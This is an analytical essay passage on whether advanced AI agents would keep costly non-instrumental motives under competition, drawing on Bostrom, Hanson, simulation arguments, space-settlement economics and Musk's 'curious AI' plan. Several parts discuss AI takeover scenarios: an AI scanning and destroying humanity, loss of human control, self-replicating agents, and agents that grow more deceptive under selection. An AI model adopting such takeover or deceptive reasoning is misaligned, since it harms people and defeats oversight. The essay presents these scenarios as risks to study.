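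The argument doesn't support the idea that a superintelligence would have no costly final motives. The cube maker is a counterexample, because it spends everything it has on titanium cubes, which bring in no resources and which it wants for their own sake. It acts without a material return on a far larger scale than Rodia or Carelli did. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to have such a simple goal. They imagine one that wants 200 different things, including symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. Saving memory once helped it with some other goal, and it kept wanting elegant code after that reason no longer applied.

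The human taste for sugar has a similar history, and perhaps some rituals do too. An agent that cared about symmetry might build a second, useless copy of every power station so that the two sides of a valley matched. People who watched it repeat this expensive act in valley after valley, for no apparent purpose, might well call it a ritual, even though the agent would feel no devotion and have no congregation to impress.

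## Would competition remove agents that spend on such motives?

An agent that builds a useless duplicate of every power station has less left over than a neighbour that builds only what it needs. If the neighbour puts what it saves into growth, it may eventually own most of the valley they share, and duplicate power stations will be rare. Costly motives might therefore become rarer even if no agent ever had a reason to give them up.

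### All work and no fun

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people copying their minds into computers. These uploads could duplicate themselves almost instantly, and their number might double within days. No economy could grow that fast for long, so unless something limited the copying, incomes would fall towards bare subsistence. Uploads that only worked would outcompete those that kept time for jokes, art, friendship or scientific discovery. In his "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario, only repetitive labour remains, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

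Bostrom doesn't predict this. He argues that evolution can't be relied on to produce things people value. Humans enjoy dancing and conversation because such tastes were useful to their ancestors, and he sees no good reason to be confident that those tastes will stay useful.

Something similar may have happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. But farmland fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Few people would probably have chosen this outcome for humanity.

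Many costly practices survive competition today. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Such practices survive because most people now live far above subsistence and can tolerate some waste, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out every inefficient custom. Both of these conditions could change.

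### Could display save play and art?

Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as costly displays, but he gives three reasons for doubt.

Many displays in nature evolved to attract mates, and an agent that reproduces by copying itself doesn't need a mate. But mates are only one audience. Kennedy backed Apollo for other reasons, and software agents might still need to impress allies, customers or rivals.

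The second is that they may find cheaper ways to prove their qualities. Professional lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches. The chief in the earlier example spent 10 on a monument to win a reputation worth 20. If an inspector would count his granaries for 1, a strong chief would gain 19 instead of 10 and have no reason to build the monument, while a weak chief would gain nothing from an honest inspection.

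But a weak chief would gain 20 from a false report, so he could offer the inspector a bribe of 15. The inspection is convincing only if the inspector would lose more by lying than he would gain from the bribe. The inspector must also be able to judge what he is inspecting, which is much easier with grain than with loyalty. Assadi warns that if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no more transparent to them than human brains are to us.

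Experts can miss deception even in code they can read. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software that appeared to check whether a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could be made to approve an object that contained very little nuclear material. Costly displays are therefore most likely to survive where agents have to prove their motives, as worshippers do, and least likely where they only have to prove their wealth.

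Bostrom's third reason is that the surviving displays might not be worth having. They could be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song, or more like destroying goods at a potlatch than making music. This is a reason to doubt that the future would be good, but not that agents would keep putting large amounts of resources into things with no direct use.

### How fast would a spender fall behind?

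Bostrom distinguishes two ways an agent can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive indefinitely while its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster if it happened to everyone who cared about more than growth, because others would take resources that could have served better purposes.

A simple model shows how quickly the share would shrink. Two agents start with equal wealth, which grows at rate *g* if its owner reinvests everything. One agent does so. The other spends a share *s* of its growth on final motives, so its wealth grows at only (1 − *s*)*g*. After *t* years, the spender's wealth as a fraction of the reinvestor's is

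e^((1 − *s*)*gt*) / e^(*gt*) = e^(−*sgt*).

The fraction reaches one half when *t* = ln 2 / (*sg*). The table assumes growth of 5 per cent a year.

| Share of growth spent | Years until the spender has half as much | Fraction left after the reinvestor has doubled 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,390 | 1/2 |
| 5% | about 277 | 1/32 |
| 20% | about 69 | about 1/1,000,000 |

The agent that spends 20 per cent of its growth still gets richer. After 69 years, it has 16 times its original wealth, while the reinvestor has 32 times. In this model, the spender's share of total wealth therefore shrinks, but the spender does not die out.

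At any growth rate, an agent that spends a share *s* of its growth falls to half the reinvestor's wealth after the reinvestor's wealth has doubled 1/*s* times. If wealth doubled every week, an agent that spent 1 per cent of its growth would reach that point in about two years, but those hundred doublings would multiply the reinvestor's wealth by about 10³⁰. Bostrom notes that even if people spread in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. An agent that spends little of its growth might therefore never fall below half its rival's wealth, because physical limits would slow growth first.

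Slow growth is more dangerous for an agent whose spending doesn't fall with it. If rites use up 1 per cent of an agent's wealth each year and that wealth grows by only 0.5 per cent, the agent loses half of it in about 139 years. The agent could eventually die out even if nobody took anything from it.

### When the spending helps

The model also assumes that final motives bring in nothing. Suppose a motive raises the agent's growth rate by *b*. The agent keeps up with a full reinvestor if

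(1 − *s*)(*g* + *b*) ≥ *g*, or *b* ≥ *sg*/(1 − *s*).

Suppose an agent that spends nothing on such motives grows at 5 per cent. To keep up, an agent that spends 1 per cent of its growth on them needs an extra 0.05 percentage points of growth, and one that spends 20 per cent needs an extra 1.25. A curious agent could easily gain the smaller amount from a few lucky discoveries, but it would have to keep the benefit to itself. Rivals that could copy the discoveries, or find them by calculation without asking any useless questions, would grow just as fast and waste less.

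Shared rites are harder to copy piecemeal if they work by keeping a group together, as they may have done in religious communes. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a strict Anabaptist sect whose women had nine children on average in the mid-twentieth century. Hutterites oppose birth control and see large families as a blessing. Their growth shows that a demanding way of life can spread quickly if it leads followers to have many children. Because that growth came from high fertility, it is not evidence that the more demanding parts of their religion helped.

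An agent can also postpone its spending. If one agent spends 20 per cent of its growth every year for 300 years while another reinvests everything, the second ends up with about 20 times as much. It could then spend 95 per cent of its wealth on cathedrals and still have as much left as the first. Competition therefore favours agents whose final motives can be satisfied later. An agent that collects facts or builds monuments loses little by waiting, but one that values fasting every week cannot make up 300 years of missed fasts at the end.

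A patient agent's values may change before it spends anything, or its successors may hold them more weakly. Others may also take its wealth. Bostrom doubts that property rights would always hold against much more powerful rivals, who might use force or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. He adds that a million people could all want play and art to survive, but each leave it to the others to pay for them.

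### The race for unclaimed stars

In the growth model, each agent owns its wealth from the start. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) considers resources that nobody owns until someone reaches them. Colonists land at a star, build up an economy and launch "seeds" to more distant stars, where the first to arrive takes everything. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that nobody can enforce claims to empty stars. If the process lasts long enough, those who can sustain the fastest advance will dominate the frontier, whatever the first colonists wanted.

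Let *x* be the distance between one colony and the next, and *T* the time from one landing to the next. The frontier colonists are those with the highest speed *x*/*T* that still lets them replace themselves:

*G* = *R*/(*CA*) ≥ 1.

Here *R* is the amount of resources a colony has for seeds, *C* is the amount each seed requires, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the very front, *G* is 1. If a colony needs to launch 1,000 seeds for one to survive, it launches as soon as it has enough resources for 1,000. If it waited until it had enough for 2,000, it would found two colonies on average, but a neighbour that launched earlier would reach the next star first.

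Under these conditions, colonies that spend even a little on anything other than expansion would gradually disappear from the front. Suppose 1,000 seeds found one new colony on average, and a colony spends 1 per cent of its resources on an observatory, so it launches only 990. On average it founds 0.99 new colonies. If its descendants do the same, their expected number at the front falls to 37 per cent of the original after 100 generations and to about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. They could avoid this by waiting to build more seeds, but then they would fall behind the front.

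The result depends on many generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which takes only a few generations and so gives competition fewer chances to select among colonists. After three generations, the observatory builders would still have 97 per cent of their original number at the front.

Assadi describes groups that compete as hard as anyone until they are safe, and only then live by their own values. A colony could do this by launching its 1,000 seeds first, then building the observatory with whatever was left. Hanson expects colonists behind the frontier to keep chasing it, but only if they have kept the preferences that selection favoured there. He leaves open how property rights, cooperation between colonies or changing values would affect these colonists.

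### After somebody has won

An agent with no rivals does not face this pressure. If the titanium-cube maker controlled everything within reach, it could turn its last factory into cubes without anyone overtaking it. Bostrom calls a world with a single highest decision-making power a singleton. That power could be a world government, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine.

A singleton could also protect other agents' final motives, for example by taxing pure reinvestors and subsidising everyone else. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could do this for long, because a country that subsidised play would fall behind those that didn't. A few playful agents might survive a war for resources by joining the winning side early, if the allies could commit themselves permanently.

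Assadi allows for more possibilities. Competition might lose its force under a world government, under strong agreements between independent powers, or if defence became much easier than attack. Some foragers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. If competition always decides the outcome when all three conditions are absent, then

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no defensive advantage),

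where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who put them at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5 should think there is at least a 28 per cent chance that competition will decide. These numbers are only for illustration, and Assadi does not defend an estimate. The true chance could be higher, since a world government might exist and do nothing. It might also ban the very rites that competition would have removed. In Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome likewise depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

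### Selection on AI systems now

Today's AI systems mostly don't own anything or decide how much to reinvest, but companies copy some of them and drop others. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises without that control. So far, developers and customers have mostly acted as breeders.

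In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare selection among AI systems to domestication. Dan Hendrycks had argued in 2023 that AI systems vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates, so natural selection will tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders can select for docility just as easily. A lapdog would do badly among wolves, but it has many descendants because people like it. Similarly, a model's curiosity could use extra computing time and still spread if users enjoyed talking to a curious model. However, users can judge only whether a model seems curious, which may have little to do with what it would give up to learn something.

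In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different instructions and had them solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. Agents in one market paid a 500-unit fine for a wrong answer, and agents in another paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. The agents never learned the rules of the market.

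| | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per problem, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, a typical agent at first lost about 209 units a round, which would have bankrupted it in the fifth round. The survivors had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from one original agent.

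The experiment did not test curiosity, but the same pressure would presumably remove an agent that spent tokens on questions of its own. The pressure also removed useful reasoning, because this market paid for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real systems limit or charge for tokens, although customers who check the work are less likely to keep an agent that is usually wrong.

The collapse in accuracy also shows that selecting for one trait can change a linked trait that nobody chose. Such links could preserve some useless motives. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more averse to tedious work. If the same training produces both traits, customers who choose the most capable model will also get the aversion, even though none of them wants it.

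Selection for pleasing people has other side effects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. Such an agent would have few projects of its own. In the simulated auctions of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revised their strategies while competing for bids became more deceptive, even though honest strategies could still succeed. Customers who expect deception have more reason to pay for audits or demand proof that is hard to fake.

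It is unclear how long people will control this selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can test only what a complex system does, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics, and that a deployed model has no stake in whether anyone copies it. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents because he agrees that uncontrolled selection could be dangerous. An agent that had to earn the money for its own copies would be in much the same position as the spender in the growth model, since any money it spent on a rite or a useless question would leave it with less to pay for the next copy.

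## What do these motives imply for simulations, space settlement and human survival?

Even if competition makes these motives rare, a few agents that keep them could have large effects. A single enthusiast with a big enough computer could simulate the whole human past, and one self-copying probe could begin to settle the galaxy. Human survival, however, may depend on what the most powerful agent happens to want.

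### Who would simulate their ancestors?

Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, considers "posthuman" civilisations, which have most of the technology that the laws of physics allow. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. By his estimate, a computer with the mass of a large planet could replay the entire mental history of humanity in a tiny fraction of a second. A posthuman civilisation could therefore run a huge number of these "ancestor-simulations" with very little of its resources. Bostrom argues that at least one of the following must be true:

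1. Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *D* be the probability that a civilisation like ours dies out first, *f* the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are willing and able to run such simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If we are equally likely to be any of the people with experiences like ours, then

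P(we are simulated) ≥ (1 − *D*)*fN* / ((1 − *D*)*fN* + 1).

Suppose half of all civilisations die out before becoming posthuman, 1 per cent of the rest run simulations, and each of those runs a million. Then (1 − *D*)*fN* is 5,000, and the probability that we are simulated is at least 5,000/5,001, or 99.98 per cent. This lower limit would fall below one half only if fewer than two in a million posthuman civilisations ran simulations.

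The second alternative therefore requires advanced civilisations to be very similar. They might all conclude that it is wrong to create people who will suffer, but Bostrom notes that they would also need some way to stop members who disagreed. Or they might all lose interest. Beings that already understood history might learn nothing from replaying it, and could get pleasure with fewer resources by stimulating their brains directly. But many people today would run an ancestor-simulation if they had the means, so their descendants' motives would have to differ greatly from theirs.

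### The chance that nobody wants to

Suppose 1,000 agents could each afford such a simulation, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to run one. If their motives are independent, the chance that none of them wants to is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. On average, ten of them would want to. A forecaster can therefore be 99 per cent sure that any particular agent won't be interested, and still be almost certain that some agent will.

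The answer is very different if the agents' motives have a common source. Suppose the agents are copies of a smaller number of designs, and each design has a 1 per cent chance of producing agents that want to run simulations.

| Number of separate designs among the 1,000 agents | Chance that no agent wants to |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

Similar training can have the same effect as copying. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the usual way of training agents removes all interest in the past, and a 10 per cent chance that it leaves each agent with a one in ten chance of being interested. Each agent's overall chance of being interested is still 1 per cent, but the chance that none is interested is now about 90 per cent. Future agents on Earth may well be this closely related. A few companies train most of the leading models, and in most runs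 of the simulated market described earlier, all the surviving agents descended from one original.

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Keith Harris argues that running an ancestor-simulation would be dangerous for any civilisation that might itself be simulated. The simulated people might build simulations of their own, and so on, until the computers supporting all of them were overloaded. Anyone running a simulation that contained further simulations might also shut it down to protect themselves. A civilisation that cared about its survival would therefore have a reason not to start, however much it wanted to see its ancestors. Civilisations that evolved independently around different stars might all have this same reason.

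This argument works only if almost every civilisation is careful. In the example above, two reckless ones in a million would be enough to make it as likely as not that we are simulated. Harris replies that a civilisation has to take threats to its existence seriously to become able to run simulations. But the deterrent also weakens as it succeeds, because if nobody runs simulations, a civilisation considering running one is probably not in one itself and has little to fear. Harris credits the philosopher Preston Greene with showing that this makes the expected utility of running a simulation unstable.

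### Simulations as a means

An agent might also run simulations without caring about the past. A forum post, *Our Reality*, suggests that we are living in a simulation run by a superintelligence with a simple goal, such as making paperclips. As it spreads through space, it may meet superintelligences that other species have built. By simulating many species up to the point where they build one, it could estimate what its rivals will want, how heavily to arm itself and which of them it could trade with.

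The post itself lists several weaknesses in this idea. For example, the paperclip maker might never expect to meet a rival, or it might estimate what rivals want without simulating anyone. One commenter adds that engineers don't simulate aeroplanes molecule by molecule, because much simpler models predict well enough.

Suppose perfect knowledge of its rivals would save the paperclip maker 10 units of military spending. A full simulation would provide that knowledge at a cost of 2 units, for a net gain of 8. A rough model would cost 0.01 and save 9, for a net gain of 8.99, so the paperclip maker should use the rough model. If the rough model saved only 7, its net gain would be 6.99, and the paperclip maker should run the full simulation.

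Forecasting that somebody will simulate civilisations like ours doesn't require assuming a particular motive, since a purely instrumental one could be enough. Forecasting that the simulations will contain conscious people is harder to justify on instrumental grounds, because an agent that only wants a prediction will stop adding detail when the prediction stops improving. An agent that wanted to recreate its ancestors for their own sake would have a reason to keep adding detail.

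The simulators' motives would also affect what they did with us. Elon Musk said in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that simulators would probably end boring simulations, so the most interesting outcome is the most likely. That might be true if the simulators wanted entertainment. But a paperclip maker studying its rivals would keep even a dull simulation running while it was informative, and might end any simulation, however interesting, once it had its answer.

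### Would settling the solar system pay?

Stuart Armstrong, who has written about both AI and space settlement, thinks people may settle the solar system for reasons more like those behind the Apollo programme than those behind a mine. In *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics*, he outlines an argument that he doesn't necessarily accept. Asteroids contain huge amounts of metal, but buyers care about the cost of getting a little more of it, just as a thirsty person values a nearby glass of water more than a reservoir across a mountain range.

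A pipeline to the reservoir might eventually provide cheaper water, but only if enough people used it. If it costs a million times what it saves on each barrel, a city that uses a million barrels a year recovers the cost in one year, while a village that uses a thousand needs a thousand years. Armstrong thinks Earth resembles the village, because it has plenty of material and its economy is growing mainly in services. People could collect solar power, and do most other profitable things in space, near Earth or on the Moon. He therefore expects people to go further out for exploration, prestige, tourism, military advantage or escape.

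One reader disagreed about how long Earth would remain a village. Energy use doubles every few decades, and the reader estimated that after about ten more doublings it would equal most of the sunlight that reaches the planet. That would take a few centuries at the present rate, or less if growth sped up.

Musk thinks AI will reach Earth's limits much sooner. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, he emphasised that computing in space could grow without those limits, according to Fortune (2026). Dwarkesh Patel objected in an interview with Musk, also published by Cheeky Pint, that energy makes up only 10 to 15 per cent of a data centre's cost. Even if the share is 15 per cent and energy in orbit is free, the saving disappears if everything else costs 18 per cent more there, which is quite possible when nobody can easily repair a broken chip. Cheap energy alone is therefore a weak reason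 to move, but a shortage of sites or power on Earth would be a stronger one. Musk's motives also don't seem purely economic, since he said "I really want to see that" about a machine that would fling satellites off the Moon.

### Would a probe to another star repay its cost?

Carl Shulman reaches a very different conclusion about the stars on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines a probe that reaches a star, builds copies of itself, and then surrounds the star with solar collectors. It could use the energy to do research or make films, and send the results home by radio. It could also launch more probes without using more resources from the people who sent the first one.

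By his figures, a star like the Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much energy in a year as it takes to send the probe. But investors value a distant return less than an immediate one. The table uses Shulman's discount factors to show what the first year's harvest would be worth at launch, as a multiple of the energy spent on the mission.

| Years until the harvest | Discounting at 3% a year | Discounting at 7% a year |
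|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| 500 | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 130 | almost 0 |

Adding all the later harvests would multiply these figures by about 33 at a discount rate of 3 per cent and 14 at 7 per cent. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach a nearby star in about 50 years and easily recover the energy used to send it. At a hundredth of the speed of light, whether it recovers that energy depends heavily on how patient the investors are.

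The table favours the probe because it counts energy at a distant star as equal in value to energy at home. If the senders received only a trillionth of that value, then at 3 per cent a 50-year mission would still return in the first year nearly 500 times the energy spent on it, but a 500-year mission would never be worth the energy spent on it. The table also leaves out the cost of designing a machine that can build an entire industry by itself.

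Armstrong and Shulman disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Shulman accepts that settling other planets would be expensive and bring few benefits in the short run. He thinks a base in Antarctica or under the sea would be a cheaper refuge from disaster. His calculation applies to a later time, when robots can copy themselves and Earth's resources are running short. The senders would then have to pay for only one probe, and scarcity at home would give them a use for whatever it produced. But the same robots could also mine Earth more cheaply, so they alone would not make space profitable while Earth still has plenty.

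Shulman's calculation also assumes that the senders will get the benefits. If the colony kept its discoveries or sold them at full price, everyone might want it to exist but prefer that someone else pay for it. The senders also need to be confident that nobody will take their investment in the meantime. A 2 per cent annual wealth tax would make even an immortal investor discount the future by at least 2 per cent a year.

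People have shown little of the necessary patience so far. In Scientific American's *Why Would Anyone Invest in Interstellar Travel?*, the economic historian Leslie Hannah says it is hard to fund even projects that take 20 years to pay back, and he can't think of a precedent for anything as slow as an interstellar voyage. The closest example he could suggest was the Suez Canal, but its shareholders started to get their money back fairly quickly. His observations are good evidence about companies run by people who will retire in 20 years, but weaker evidence about machines that could wait for centuries.

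An agent that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't need customers, and the probe doesn't have to send anything home, because the agent values a cube near another star as much as one on Earth. It still has to trust the probe to keep making cubes.

Near-term settlement beyond the Moon therefore probably does need a motive other than profit, although any of several would do. Such settlement may also be fragile, since people who go for prestige may stop when they have won it, as the Moon landings did in 1972. Settlement of the stars by advanced machines needs no curiosity or love of adventure, as long as some agent has a use for more resources and can wait for them. Shulman thinks it implausible that every civilisation would decline to expand, because that would again require them all to be extremely alike. (Where nobody owns the stars,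 a race to claim them could also push agents to expand sooner than they would like.)

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he proposed to make AI safe by making it as curious as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his reasoning that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because humanity is "much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

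In the 2026 interview, he argued more fully that destroying humanity would let an AI make only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and that it would lose the chance to see how people develop. Shulman's figures support the first part. Earth's surface receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that was already collecting the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth alone.

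But Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so its share of the nearby building material is much larger than its share of sunlight. An AI that starts on Earth will also need Earth's resources most before it expands into space, so people would have to survive that period first.

Patel pressed Musk on whether people are the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that they are at least more interesting than rocks, and that an AI would want variety as well as large numbers. But rocks are a poor comparison, because an AI looking for variety could fill Earth with thousands of new kinds of mind. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human.

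Even an AI especially interested in people might not need living ones. Soares says in a footnote to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects a maximally curious AI to scan everybody, destroy their bodies and study simulations of them instead.

Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10²⁷. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴², so it could simulate everyone alive with less than a millionth of a billionth of its capacity. An AI that wanted to know how humanity would develop could turn Earth into such a computer and simulate a vast number of possible futures instead of watching one. A simulation might miss something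 that only real people would do, but the AI would leave Earth intact for that reason only if it valued the difference more than everything else it could do with the planet.

People might fare badly even if the AI kept them. Alexander points out that fruit flies seldom benefit from the curiosity of the scientists who study them. An AI might make half of humanity miserable and use the other half as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted to know about happy people and then stop studying them.

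Suppose the AI learns 100 new things in the first century by leaving people free, and the number halves each century after that. If it could always learn 20 things a century by using Earth for something else, it would leave people free for three centuries and stop in the fourth, when it would learn only 12.5 things from them. It would lose interest once people taught it less than the next best use of the planet, even if they were still partly unpredictable.

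Patel also objected that people are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people could wipe chimpanzees out but have chosen to protect them in reserves. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he would tell his company's AI, Grok, to expand human consciousness as well. That instruction gives the AI a second motive, which it wouldn't need if curiosity were enough.

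His forecast therefore needs the AI to have a final motive, a desire for living people to flourish in freedom that no scan, experiment or new kind of mind could satisfy instead. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a stranger route to survival, though they don't consider it a happy ending. Even an AI without curiosity might keep digital records of people and eventually sell a copy to aliens, who might then run the people for their own purposes.

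### Could anyone give an AI that motive?

Alexander doubts that developers could give an advanced AI the right kind of curiosity. An AI rewarded for exploring jungles and icy moons might learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. The easiest way to achieve this would be to empty the solar system, leaving nothing to know. Or the AI might find random noise more interesting than people because noise is more complex, much as the agents in the maze preferred the television. Alexander adds that an AI that follows orders can be told to try being curious and then to stop, whereas one built only to be curious might not obey.

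In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok as evidence that it is hard to give an AI exactly the motive one intends. They recall that after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that xAI could not reliably control what Grok said in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about a later system's motives. Patel argued that an AI could care about the truth in physics and still treat people badly, since physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while serving brutal governments. Musk replied that these were probabilities, not certainties, and that trying was better than not trying.

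The company has kept the slogan but says less about the safety argument. *Understand the Universe*, a page published under its new name, SpaceXAI, describes a mission to build tools that help researchers and advance human understanding. Such a tool doesn't need to be curious itself, and the mission description doesn't mention an AI that would spare people because it found them interesting.

Musk still expects people to lose control of AI, according to a report by The Information cited in Landymore (2026), *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. He reportedly told staff in August that this was inevitable and that his company therefore had to build such an AI before others did. Landymore asks why it would matter who came first if nobody could control the result. Musk's earlier interview offers a possible answer, because he said there that people could still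 try to give an AI good values even if they could not control it later. But building it first would help only if his company knew how to give it those values.
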